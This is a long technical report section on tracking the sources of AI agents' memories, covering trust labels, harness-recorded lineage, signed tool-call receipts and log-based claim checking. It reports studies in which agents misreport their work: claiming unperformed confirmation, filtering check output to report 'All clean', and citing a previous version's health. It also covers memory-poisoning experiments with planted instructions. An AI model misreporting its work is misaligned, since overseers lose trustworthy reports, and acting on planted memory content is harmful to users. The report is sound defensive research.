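GPT-5.6 Luna judged which memories counted as upgrades. Two other models reviewed a large sample that included the hardest cases, and using the majority verdict changed fewer than 1% of the results. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found the same loss of source with smaller, older models. They propose having the harness attach each memory's source and trusting a merged memory only as much as its least trusted source.

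#### What an agent does with the memory

Zhan and colleagues also gave an agent memories directly, along with a task that depended on the claim, such as filling in a profile. The agent was supposed to act on the claim if the user had stated it and hold back otherwise.

| What the memory contained | Acted without the user's endorsement | Acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
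| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source in words, and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the agents had no way to tell the two cases apart. The general warning made them more cautious about everything, much as the instruction to distrust memory did in Kwon's tests. Naming the source in the sentence had only a modest effect, which also fits Kwon's results.

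The labels worked far better than Kwon's "unverified" tag. One likely reason is that the prompt defined them. By its definitions, an "Authorized" claim had the user's direct support, while an "Unendorsed" one could not settle a protected detail without confirmation. The models were also newer. GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1% of the unendorsed claims when it had only the label, so a definition doesn't guarantee a model will follow it.

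These labels rank permission, not reliability. The researchers' policy gives every tool result the lowest label because a tool can't speak for the user. So the count of 12 cartons would be labeled "Unendorsed", even though the stock system is the grocery agent's best source.

### Identifying the source from the transcript

The labels in that table were correct by design, since the researchers knew who had made each claim. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a model could supply the labels by separating the labeling from the writing. One model wrote the memories. Another then received the numbered transcript and the finished list of memories, and picked the message that most directly established each one. Ordinary code, rather than the model, set each label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool.

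Seven models matched between 85.8% (GPT-5.4 mini) and 92.9% (GLM-5.2) of memories to the right message. Their source labels were right more often, 89.3–95.9% of the time, because a wrongly chosen message often came from the same speaker as the right one.

For the final test, the researchers chose Qwen3.7-Max, which had done best on a separate set of conversations. On 4,453 new memories, it agreed with the reference on the exact message in 97.7% of cases and on the label in 98.7%. The reference came from another model, so these figures measure agreement between two models. Label agreement was also high partly because about 80% of the memories came from the user, so a program that labeled every memory as the user's would have scored about 80%.

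Accuracy on each kind of source is more informative:

| Source according to the reference | Memories | Labeled correctly | Mislabeled as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3,555 | 99.2% | – |
| Tool | 879 | 97.5% | 22 |
| Assistant | 19 | 68.4% | 4 |

The model rarely credited the user with something a tool had returned. It was least reliable at labeling the assistant's own statements, although 19 memories are too few for a firm estimate.

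In the complete system, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. Without labels, it took an unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases. With the predicted labels, it took none, and it completed 140 authorized tasks, compared with 139 without them. Labels couldn't restore claims that the memory writer had dropped, which is one reason the model completed only 40% of the authorized tasks.

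This is the best result so far for a source label supplied by a model, and it shows how to ask for one. The model had the original transcript and only had to point to a message, which is easier to check than a label written from memory. The system has to do this before compaction discards the transcript.

Having code label each note by its matched source would solve only part of the problem for the five labels used here. A user's message corresponds to "told" and a tool's output to "observed", but an assistant message could contain an inference, a recalled fact or an assumption. And if a model matched query B to the note that no oat milk is on order, the code would label the note "observed" even though it is an inference.

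### Mistaking a summary for one's own work

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) found in *Wait...what was I doing?* that individual claims in a summary still need labels, even when a notice at the top tells the agent that the earlier conversation is gone.

They studied a session in which a coding agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, had to remove stray line breaks and spaces from text that the user copied by selecting it with the mouse. The agent worked out that an add-on could intercept the program's copy function and decided to build one, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that the original idea was impossible.

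Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and varied only the information the agent could work from. Scorers then checked whether the finished code followed the original plan, without knowing which method each run had used.

| What the agent had to work from | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| All user messages and the agent's visible text, word for word, with guidance on what was missing | 24 of 35 |
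| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A digest cut down by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the model writing the summary couldn't see. Of the 35 summaries, 26 flatly stated that an add-on could not do the job, although the agent had concluded that it could.

In 31 of the 35 runs, the agent working from these summaries mentioned the compaction or referred to its record as something reported to it. In 12 runs, the agent doubted a particular claim and checked it, almost always a claim that a quick test could settle. But agents treated the verdict that the plan was impossible as settled, and some treated it as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in, although it had not.

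When labeling sources, these agents treated something they had been told as something they had established. They identified the whole record as second-hand but didn't track the source of each claim in it.

The false verdict may not have determined whether agents followed the plan. In the Qwen runs, Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between a summary's claims and the agent's choice, and several agents rejected a strongly negative summary after rereading the program's code. The result was starker with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which followed the plan in none of its 20 runs with a summary, compared with 14 of 20 with the word-for-word record.

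That record may have worked because it kept the agent's own sentences about what it was checking and why. A later reader could infer the plan from those sentences even though the decision itself was missing. The rule-based digest wasn't written by a model either, but it kept the agent's own words only from the most recent stretch and did no better than a model-written summary.

The guidance listed which kinds of content were gone, explained how to search the stored history, and stated that earlier claims still needed evidence. Without it, 20 of 35 runs followed the plan, compared with 24 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidance did change what agents looked for. With it, 8 of their 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, and 6 of those recovered the plan. Without it, no searches were about either.

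All of this comes from one decision in one session, and the authors designed the method that performed best. They registered the comparisons between methods in advance, but their account of what the agents believed comes from an exploratory, AI-assisted reading of the transcripts.

### Storing several possibilities

The methods described so far are meant to preserve the qualification attached to a single conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes storing several conclusions, each with its own probability.

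The aim is to prevent what they call *self-reinforcing error*, in which an agent records that a service has failed after a few timeouts and so never tries it again. With a belief memory, the grocery agent would store two explanations for the timeout of query C:

| Question | Possible answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the product-sheet query time out? | The service is down | 0.40 |
| Why did the product-sheet query time out? | The service was briefly overloaded | 0.50 |

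The model assigns the starting probabilities when it writes the entries. They don't have to add up to 1, because each one measures how strongly the evidence supports that answer by itself. When a new observation supports an answer, the system raises its probability by a rule called *noisy-OR*:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the old probability and $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. If a second timeout supports "the service is down" with a strength of 0.30, the probability rises from 0.40 to 1 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.58. A third timeout of the same strength would raise it to 0.71. The probability is capped at 0.99, so no answer becomes certain. If a later call succeeds and so supports the other explanation, the system lowers the probability of "the service is down" to 0.25.

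When the agent searches its memory, the system ranks entries by how relevant and recent they are. It returns all the stored answers to a question along with their probabilities, so the agent can see that a brief overload is still possible and try the query again.

Liao and colleagues tested the design on questions about long conversations and on household tasks in a simulated environment. It had the best average performance of the memory systems they compared. Those tests measure whether the agent gives the right answer or finishes the task, not whether claims stored with a probability of 0.70 are correct 70% of the time. They may not be, because the model generates the initial probabilities, and models tend to be overconfident.

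The design protects uncertainty from rewriting that deletes a "probably", because it stores the probability as a number in a separate field and gives each alternative its own entry. But the update rule treats every observation as independent evidence. Six observations with a strength of 0.30 would raise a probability from 0.40 to 0.93, even if all six were copies of one remark. An entry holds a question, an answer and a probability but no source, so an agent reading it could not tell that the observations were copies.

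## Source records kept by the harness

A model that labels its own notes has to work out where their content came from. The harness can record much of this while the agent works, because it runs every tool call and assembles every prompt.

### Recording sources without asking the model

For the grocery agent, the process could look like this:

1. The model requests query B. The harness gives the call an identifier, stores the tool's name, the arguments and the time, and runs the query.
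2. The tool responds. The harness stores the output and whether the call succeeded, then passes the output to the model.
3. Before each step, the harness builds the model's prompt and saves a list of the identifiers of everything in it.
4. The model writes a note. The harness stores the text and attaches the list from that step, along with the time and the writer.
5. A later session opens the note. The harness adds the note's own identifier to the list of what is in view, so anything the agent writes next will link back to it.

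The model contributes only the wording of the note. The same steps work for a compaction summary, which would link to every message in the prompt the model wrote it from. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no measurable loss of accuracy when they recorded which conversation turns each memory came from.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a Python library that keeps records of this kind. Its purpose is to stop text from outside sources from triggering payments and other sensitive actions. Here is roughly what its record for note 2 would contain:

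| Field | Value for note 2 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | N2 |
| Text | "No oat milk is on order." |
| Writer | The agent |
| Time | 09:14 |
| Parents (what was in view) | A, B, C, D |
| Weight of each link, from 0 to 1 | 1 for each parent, unless the system estimates it more finely |
| Hash of the source data | A short code that changes if the data changes |
| Hash of the prompt | The same for everything the model had in view |
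| Trust level | The lowest level among the parents |

The library also signs each record to reveal tampering. When someone deletes a note, the library keeps the original record and adds a marker with the reason.

Ouyang and Hou define a parent as anything in the context when the agent wrote the note, but their library keeps only the most recent list of retrieved entries. It would apparently fail to link the note to an entry that the agent retrieved two searches earlier, even if that entry was still in the context.

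In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues recommend further fields, including the operation that produced the note, the evidence that supports it and a confidence level. A harness can record the operation because it starts each compaction or consolidation itself. Choosing the evidence and setting the confidence level require judgment.

These records fit an existing standard, *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C. It describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. Dublin Core summarizes an agent as something that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the term covers both the shop's owner and the language model. Query B is an activity that generated an entity, the 30 rows. Writing note 2 is another activity, which used the rows and generated the note.

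A harness can log what each step used and generated. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, it can't log whether a note depended on the rows the step used; someone would have to test that, for example by rerunning the step without them. PROV has no link for whether the rows support the note, because it describes how things were produced and doesn't compare their contents.

### What the log settles about the five notes

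| Note | What the log settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop has 12 cartons of oat milk. | Query A ran and returned 12 | Whether the shelf holds 12 |
| 2. No oat milk is on order. | Query B matched 60 orders and returned 30, none of them for oat milk | Whether the note restates those rows or goes beyond them |
| 3. Unopened oat milk keeps for about nine months. | Query C failed, and no other entry gives a shelf life | Where the figure came from, and whether it is right |
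| 4. The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays. | The owner wrote this at 09:11 | Whether the owner is right |
| 5. The Thursday van will come before the shop opens. | No entry gives an arrival time | Whether the agent had any reason to think so |

A program could label notes 1 and 4 on its own, because the number 12 appears in the output of query A and message D arrived through the owner's channel. Even exact matches need some care, since 12 could also be a quantity in one of the 30 orders. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs from agents that operate computers, links a tool's output to a later call only if the call repeats a distinctive string, such as a web address or a file name, that occurs in exactly one output. The paper treats the link as evidence that the agent reused a value, not that one step depended on the other.

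The log can rule out "observed" for note 3, but it can't show which of the other labels is right. "Recalled from training" and "assumed" both describe content that isn't in the log, and the difference between them is internal to the model.

The log isn't enough to judge note 2, but the harness could add a warning to every note that links to a truncated result, without interpreting the note. The warning would also appear on notes that the truncated output fully supports, such as the note that half of the open orders are missing.

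The log helps little with confidence labels. It records when query A ran, so a later session can see that the stock count is a day old, but it doesn't record how often the stock system is wrong or how often this agent's conclusions from order lists are correct.

### When everything in view counts as a source

All five notes link to A, B, C and D, because all four entries were in the prompt when the agent wrote the notes. These *coarse* links include every log entry that the model could have used, but they hardly narrow the search. Someone checking note 1 has to read four entries instead of one, and after a day's work they could have to read hundreds. Note 3 also links to all four entries, although its content came from none of them.

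Coarse links do more damage when they determine how far to trust a note. Suppose the agent had also opened a supplier's web page that morning. Every note it wrote with the page in view would get the page's low trust level, even the note of the delivery day, which came straight from the owner. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, rejects labels for whole sessions for this reason. It describes them as sound, because they never miss an untrusted source, but unusable, because one web excerpt makes most of a session's memory inaccessible. Labels for single items avoid this only if the system correctly identifies which passages each item came from.

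#### Estimating which source a sentence came from

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the source of each sentence an agent writes, using a program that runs alongside the agent. The program first finds the passage in each input document whose words are closest in meaning to the sentence. It then compares the whole sentence with each of these passages and assigns it to the closest one. The program uses the similarity as a confidence score and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed a sentence 66% to a tool's output and 34% to the model.

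Hou and colleagues tested the program on answers by three models to ten Chinese questions, each with a web page as context. It correctly identified the main source (the user's question, the web page or the model) for 66–79% of sentences. When they combined the cases into longer sessions, accuracy fell to 55–63%. The test is small, with 63 to 70 sentences per model, and a language model helped prepare the reference labels.

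A simpler method, which compared each sentence with every sentence in the input, was right only 41–57% of the time. The web pages had thousands of sentences and the questions had two or three, so the closest match was often on the web page by chance. Any system that links notes to tool outputs by similarity could wrongly favor the longest output for the same reason.

#### Links that weaken along a chain

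Ouyang and Hou offer two finer alternatives to coarse links. A second model can score how much each parent influenced the note, or the system can read the influence from the attention values of an open-weight model, which show how strongly it drew on each part of its context. Both give each link a weight between 0 and 1. The note then takes its trust level from the parents with strong links:

$$t(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} t(p)$$

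$t(c)$ is the level of note $c$, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link from parent $p$ to note $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold a link's weight must exceed. With coarse links, every weight is 1 and the note takes the level of its least trusted parent.

The threshold creates a new risk when agents write notes from other notes. In one test, Ouyang and Hou scripted weights that started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each rewriting, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a claim from a web page keeps its low trust label through four rewritings and loses it at the fifth. If the fifth note has no strong parent, the rule marks it as fully trusted. Developers can reverse that default, but doing so causes more false alarms.

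Finer links therefore depend on the model's judgment, or on a measure of similarity that can be wrong just as often. A harness could keep both broad and finer links by storing the full list of what was in view and letting a model mark the likely source within it. Qwen3.7-Max did well at a similar task when Zhan and colleagues had it match memories to messages. If the model picks the wrong entry, the right one is still on the list.

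#### Finding the evidence again

Recorded links can also help an agent find the evidence behind an old result. Wang, Ju and colleagues gave every passage in a log an exact address based on its event, field and character position. They tested retrieval with 2,000 model-written questions about synthetic agent sessions, and counted a retrieval as successful only if all the supporting passages fit within 2,048 tokens.

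Splitting the log at the boundaries between tool arguments and outputs, rather than into fixed-length windows, raised the success rate by 14.0 percentage points. A model that used the recorded links scored 5.6 points higher than a comparable model that ignored them. This gain from the links was 12.8 points on questions that needed several facts, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the links for reused values. Most of the benefit came from keeping each tool's output separate, which any harness can do.

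### Stores that separate evidence from belief

Some memory systems go further and store different kinds of content separately. One is Hindsight, the system by Latimer and colleagues discussed earlier, which gives confidence scores only to opinions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer design, MEMIR, in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, and Zhu and Wu (2026) describe another in *Agent Zero Memory*. The designs differ most in what decides where an item goes.

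| Store | Kinds of item | Who decides the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Facts about the world, the agent's experiences, opinions, summaries of people and things | A model classifies each extracted fact |
| MEMIR | Word-for-word passages, search cues, claims | The processing stage that produced the item |
| Agent Zero Memory | Events, links between people and projects, entries from the user's own notes | Fixed rules for the user's notes, a model for the rest |

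#### Hindsight

Hindsight's extraction model reads a conversation, writes two to five facts that each cover a whole exchange, and gives each a type. The separation is therefore only as reliable as the model's labels. An opinion in Hindsight is a subjective view, such as a preference for one programming language. "No oat milk is on order" isn't subjective, so the model would probably store it as a fact about the world, beside the count of 12 cartons.

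The names can also be misleading. Hindsight's "observations" are summaries that a model writes from several stored facts, so this report would class many of them as inferences.

#### MEMIR

MEMIR makes a note's type harder to get wrong. It copies the conversation word for word into short passages, and stores everything a model writes afterwards as a cue or a claim, never as a passage. Every claim has to cite at least one passage.

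A model still writes the claims and chooses which passages to cite for them. Note 2 would satisfy the rule if the model cited any of the 30 orders, although none of them supports the note.

Jin and colleagues also instruct the model to record the underlying fact rather than write claims whose main point is that someone said, asked or shared something. The owner's message would become "The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays", which no longer mentions the source. Kwon warns against dropping the source in this way, as do Zhan and colleagues. MEMIR keeps the original passage, so a reader can recover the source by following the citation, but an agent that reads only the claim can't.

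#### Agent Zero Memory

Zhu and Wu record each item's creation time, a pointer to its evidence, and its origin, such as a document, a dialogue, an inference or a manual entry. They describe a fixed mapping that takes lasting facts about the user from the user's own notes, so the system can't add anything the user didn't write. But their overview of the pipeline also lists these facts among the products of a language model's analysis. The timeline of events certainly depends on a model, which condenses chats and files into short descriptions.

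Zhu and Wu add a rule for reading, called a *citation lock*. When an agent answers from memory, the interface lets it cite only items it has opened, and the agent has to decline if it can't support its answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that this design structurally excludes fabrication, but an agent can still misreport an item it has opened, which was the most common failure when Onweller and colleagues checked research agents' citations. Zhu and Wu leave the calibration of the system's confidence scores to future work.

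All three systems score well on questions about long conversations. MEMIR, for example, averaged 48.3 out of 100 on one difficult set, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. Those tests grade the answers, so they don't measure how often an item has the wrong type or cites the wrong passage.

### Merging notes from different sources

Consolidation often combines several notes on the same subject, so the harness needs a rule for the new note's record. A cautious rule gives the merged note all the sources of the original notes, their lowest trust level and their earliest expiry date. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) uses this rule in one condition of its experiment.

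Suppose the grocery agent merges the owner's message about Thursdays with a line from a supplier's newsletter that also gives Thursday. If outside material expires after 20 sessions, the result looks like this:

| | Sources | Trust | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's message | D | Trusted | Never |
| Newsletter | Newsletter | Untrusted | After 20 sessions |
| Merged note | D and newsletter | Untrusted | After 20 sessions |

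The rule makes sense when a merged sentence mixes claims from both sources, because a reader can't tell which source each claim came from. Here, the agent rates the delivery day as less reliable than when the owner was the only source, even though the second source agrees. Twenty sessions later, it has lost the day altogether.

Motwani's experiment shows how much this problem matters in practice, and Zhan and colleagues had already found a stronger form of it. Motwani reports that task success fell to about 5% when Zhan and colleagues gave each merged memory the least permissive label among its sources.

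The alternative is never to merge notes with different trust levels. The agent then keeps the owner's statement and the newsletter's line as separate notes, so both remain available if they later conflict.

### What models do with recorded labels

Motwani ran six models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. The assistant had to remember details about invented companies, such as the account for payments. Some details came from the user and others from outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Each model completed five runs, and each run included 30 false details or instructions planted in documents.

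The harness labeled user statements as trusted. Once the model read an outside document, the harness labeled anything the model wrote later in that session as untrusted. Motwani compared a store with no source records, one with labels the model could see, and one where the harness also enforced those labels. With enforcement, an untrusted note couldn't start an action until the user confirmed it.

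| Model | Planted items that caused a wrong action: no record | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Acted when it had only untrusted notes, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 347 of 349 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 145 of 214 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 19 of 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 197 |
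| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0 of 94 |

Four models nearly always followed a visible label, and two often ignored it. Haiku's low rates are weaker evidence about labels because it saved only 6% of the planted items. Llama's 5% rate under enforcement came entirely from confirmations that the simulated user wrongly approved.

All six models could read the labels. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. Llama and Terra failed when no trusted note was available. Sonnet adjusted to the stakes, using untrusted notes for 74 of 156 drafts but for no payments or other actions. The effect of a correct label therefore depends on the model that reads it, and could change when a developer switches to a new version. Having the harness enforce the labels removes most of that dependence.

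#### The cost when nobody plants anything

Motwani repeated the runs without planted items to measure how much the labels hurt performance. The table gives the share of requests that three of the careful models completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No record | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
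| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels without enforcement led to more questions for the user because of the merging rule. The agent asked the user for a detail and saved the answer as trusted, but the next consolidation merged it with an untrusted note on the same subject, so the agent asked again. For Sonnet, 55 of 130 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied, and for Gemini, 80 of 155 were.

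The enforced version never merged notes across trust levels, and the repeated questions stopped. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, after which the harness stored it as the user's own statement. All six models scored 86% because 15 of the 105 requests with a known answer were each the first to need a particular outside fact. A shop that gets most of its information from suppliers' emails would face many more of these questions.

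Motwani wrote the whole workload, and it is simpler than real work. Every statement in a document came with a tag for its topic, so the harness never had to search for the right note. The simulated user always had the correct answer, and the planted texts were fixed templates that weren't designed to get around the labels. The percentages therefore don't predict how often these models would fail in a real office.

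#### Withdrawing a bad source

Source records make it possible to undo the effects of a source that turns out to be wrong. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. With source records, none of the planted items that the agent had saved remained in memory. Without source records, 67–93% remained, depending on the model, because nothing connected the agent's notes to the documents. The rest had already been overwritten.

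The same operation would help the grocery agent if the supplier's newsletter turned out to be a year old. But Motwani's labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing a document would also remove accurate notes the agent wrote after reading it in the same session. Motwani didn't measure how many accurate notes were lost this way.

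## Checking the model's labels against the log

Ordinary code can't determine whether a note such as note 2, "No oat milk is on order", goes beyond the log. The model can interpret the note but may label it wrongly. In a combined design, the model labels each claim and cites the log entry that supports it, and code then checks as much of the label as it can.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

Basu built a system of this kind, called NabaOS, to check agents' replies to users. The same steps would work for notes:

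1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a *receipt* with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a few facts from the output, such as senders or prices. It also stores hashes of the input and the output.
3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, and writes its reply.
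5. After the reply, the model lists its factual claims. It tags each one with a type of source and the identifier of the supporting receipt.
6. Code looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and runs the check for that tag.

The model can't forge a receipt for a call that never ran, because it doesn't have the signing key. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. A harness that keeps the full output can recount the results.

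Each tag has its own check:

| Tag | What the code checks | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | The receipt is valid, and its count and facts match the claim | Note 1 passes, because query A returned 12 |
| Inference | The facts behind the claim are in the receipt | Note 2 passes with this tag, because the 30 orders exist |
| Testimony | The agent fetched the source it cites | A claim from a supplier's web page passes if the agent opened the page |
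| Absence | The tool returned an empty result | Note 2 fails with this tag, because query B returned rows |
| No basis | Nothing; the code flags the claim as unverifiable | Note 5 gets a flag |

A sixth tag covers comparisons. Note 2 passes or fails depending on which tag the model chooses, and neither check tests whether the list of orders was complete. The absence check can also reject a sound note. If query B had returned all 60 orders and none was for oat milk, the check would still fail because the code would find 60 results instead of zero. The owner's message about Thursdays has no receipt, so a harness that used this design for notes would have to issue receipts for messages too.

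### How well the receipts work

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean, and the other 1,200 each contained one inserted error, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
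| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Because Basu inserted the errors, these rates measure how well the checker works, not how often models mislabel their claims. An agent's own errors may also be subtler than the inserted ones.

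The system depends on the model supplying tags. Claude did so in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. These figures include responses whose tags were wrong. When a response has no tags, the system treats all of its claims as having no basis.

Code can catch invented calls, wrong counts and false claims of absence without using the model's tags. It is less reliable at catching an inference tagged as a direct result, because it has to compare the claim's wording with the facts in the receipt. A model that tagged everything as a direct result would defeat this part of the check.

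#### Letting code look up who wrote a passage

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models identify the source of evidence they are given. Three models read records of coding agents' runs, answered questions about them, quoted the passages they relied on, and labeled each passage by author. Code then searched the records for each passage and looked up its author. The table shows how many citations rested on something other than the agent's own statements.

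| Model | According to the code | According to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | about 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | about 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | about 96% |

All three models overrated their evidence, even with the record in view. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted weren't in the material. Human annotators agreed with the code on only 82 of 100 sampled citations. Still, when a label depends only on who wrote something, it is safer to have the model quote the passage and let code look up the author. Zhan and colleagues got good results from a similar division of work when they matched memories to messages.

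### Claims that need a second model

Code can compare a count with a receipt, but it can't judge whether a paraphrase is accurate. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge paraphrased claims. Their system, Sauron, grades an agent's finished work against a list of requirements. An investigating model searches the log and the final files and proposes claims, each with a type and the location of its evidence.

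Code checks claims about whether a tool call took place, which of two events came first, what value is stored, and whether a file exists. A successful check settles a claim only if the claim states exactly what the code tested. All other claims go to a separate model call, which receives the claim and the cited evidence but not the investigator's reasoning. The model is instructed to reject claims that add facts, assert unsupported causes, or use words like "always" that the evidence can't establish, so it should reject a note that query B always stops after 30 rows.

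Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs of a personal assistant, which people had already graded. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative. In a separate test with 637 pairs of faulty and clean cases, where the researchers had again inserted the faults, it caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean cases. Both tests score verdicts on requirements, which may depend on several claims, so they don't measure the accuracy of a single check.

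Removing access to the log lowered F1 by 0.15, and removing the second model's check lowered it by 0.03. Sending the exact claims to the model instead of to code made almost no difference, partly because the test contained few of them.

#### Errors that agents made themselves

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about real errors, because their detector checked reports from ordinary coding sessions. GPT-6 Astra read each report alongside the record of the work, with guidance based on the kinds of misreporting the researchers had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 59.7% and 78.8%.

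Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did much worse in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, where it judged whether logs supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. Its errors mostly favored the agent that had written the claims. In a sample of 99, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person judged unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 the person judged supported.

A checker also has to confirm that the cited entry is about the same thing as the note. In one session from Yang and colleagues, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the log was for the previous version of the program. Hu and colleagues guard against this error by tying each claim to a particular run, passage and version of the source. Their software detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to move evidence from one run, passage or version to another.

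Checking whether the passage supports the claim is a separate step. Hu and colleagues improved on their simple word matching with a rule that also checks for conflicts between the claim and the passage. The rule accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the test used unfamiliar kinds of failure.

### When the log can't settle a claim

Some claims can't be settled from the log by any checker. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define when the stored evidence is enough. For any two possible runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

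$$\phi(\tau_1) = \phi(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the evidence that a run $\tau$ leaves, and $c(\tau)$ is the true answer to the question the claim addresses. The condition means that two runs that leave the same evidence must have the same answer.

Note 2 fails this condition. The log would be the same whether or not any unseen order was for oat milk, so a more capable checker wouldn't help.

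Zhu and Chang's verifier therefore returns one of three verdicts: pass, invalid or inconclusive. They used it to audit experiments in which software agents bought and sold hotel rooms. Ordinary signed receipts weren't enough to settle any of the 12 kinds of claim they examined, because the receipts omitted information such as the buyer's private preferences. When they withheld one of 30 final receipts in another test, the verifier could no longer confirm that the records or the accounts were complete, but it still confirmed that both groups had followed the same procedure.

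Sanayei and colleagues have a similar rule for claims of absence. Code can confirm that an agent never called a certain tool, because the log lists every call. But an unsuccessful search or a truncated output doesn't show that something is absent from the part nobody examined. Their rule handles note 2 better than a check for an empty result, because it would also allow the note if query B had returned all 60 orders.

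An agent can also remove the evidence itself. In another session from Yang and colleagues, the agent ran a code check but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". It then reported "All clean", though the remaining line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

If Sauron runs out of time on a requirement, it counts the requirement as unmet and records that evidence is missing. *VeriCUA* (2026), a design for checking agents that operate computers, marks such cases "unknown". That verdict is better for a note, because the next session can then look for the missing evidence. *VeriCUA* also separates evidence of what happened from the agent's own statements, which it can use to decide where to look but not to confirm a result.

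The harness can also request that evidence immediately. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of tool-equipped models, tested this on 64 cases in which Qwen3-32B needed more evidence. It reports that an automatic rule added 21 tool calls, corrected all 10 unsupported claims that were wrong, and left unchanged the 11 that were right. In the shop, such a rule would fetch the other 30 orders before the agent saved note 2.

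### What a partial checker leaves behind

Suppose an agent marks 1,000 notes "observed" and 80 of these labels are wrong. Fifty of the 80 notes misstate the log, and the other 30 are inferences. A checker catches 90% of the misstatements and half of the inferences, with no false alarms.

| Notes marked "observed" | Before the check | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled | 920 | 0 | 920 |
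| Misstate the log | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Inferences | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The check leaves 20 wrong labels among 940 notes, which lowers the error rate from 8% to 2.1%. But inferences now make up three-quarters of the wrong labels, up from three-eighths, and they are the kind that most discourages readers from checking again.

If the checker also flagged 4% of the correctly labeled notes, deleting every flagged note would remove about 37 good notes along with the 60 bad ones. The harness should therefore do more than delete flagged notes. It can correct a wrong count from the log, relabel an inference, and mark a doubtful case as unknown.

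### What no log check can supply

An inference can start from real facts and still be unsound. Code can redo a subtraction, but if the agent infers from one timeout that the product-sheet service has closed down, it can confirm only the timeout from the log. Basu explicitly excludes reasoning errors from the system's scope. A second model can judge the inference, but it could also be wrong.

A log check also can't show whether a tool's output was correct, so an error in the stock system would go unnoticed until someone looked at the shelf or the harness checked another source.

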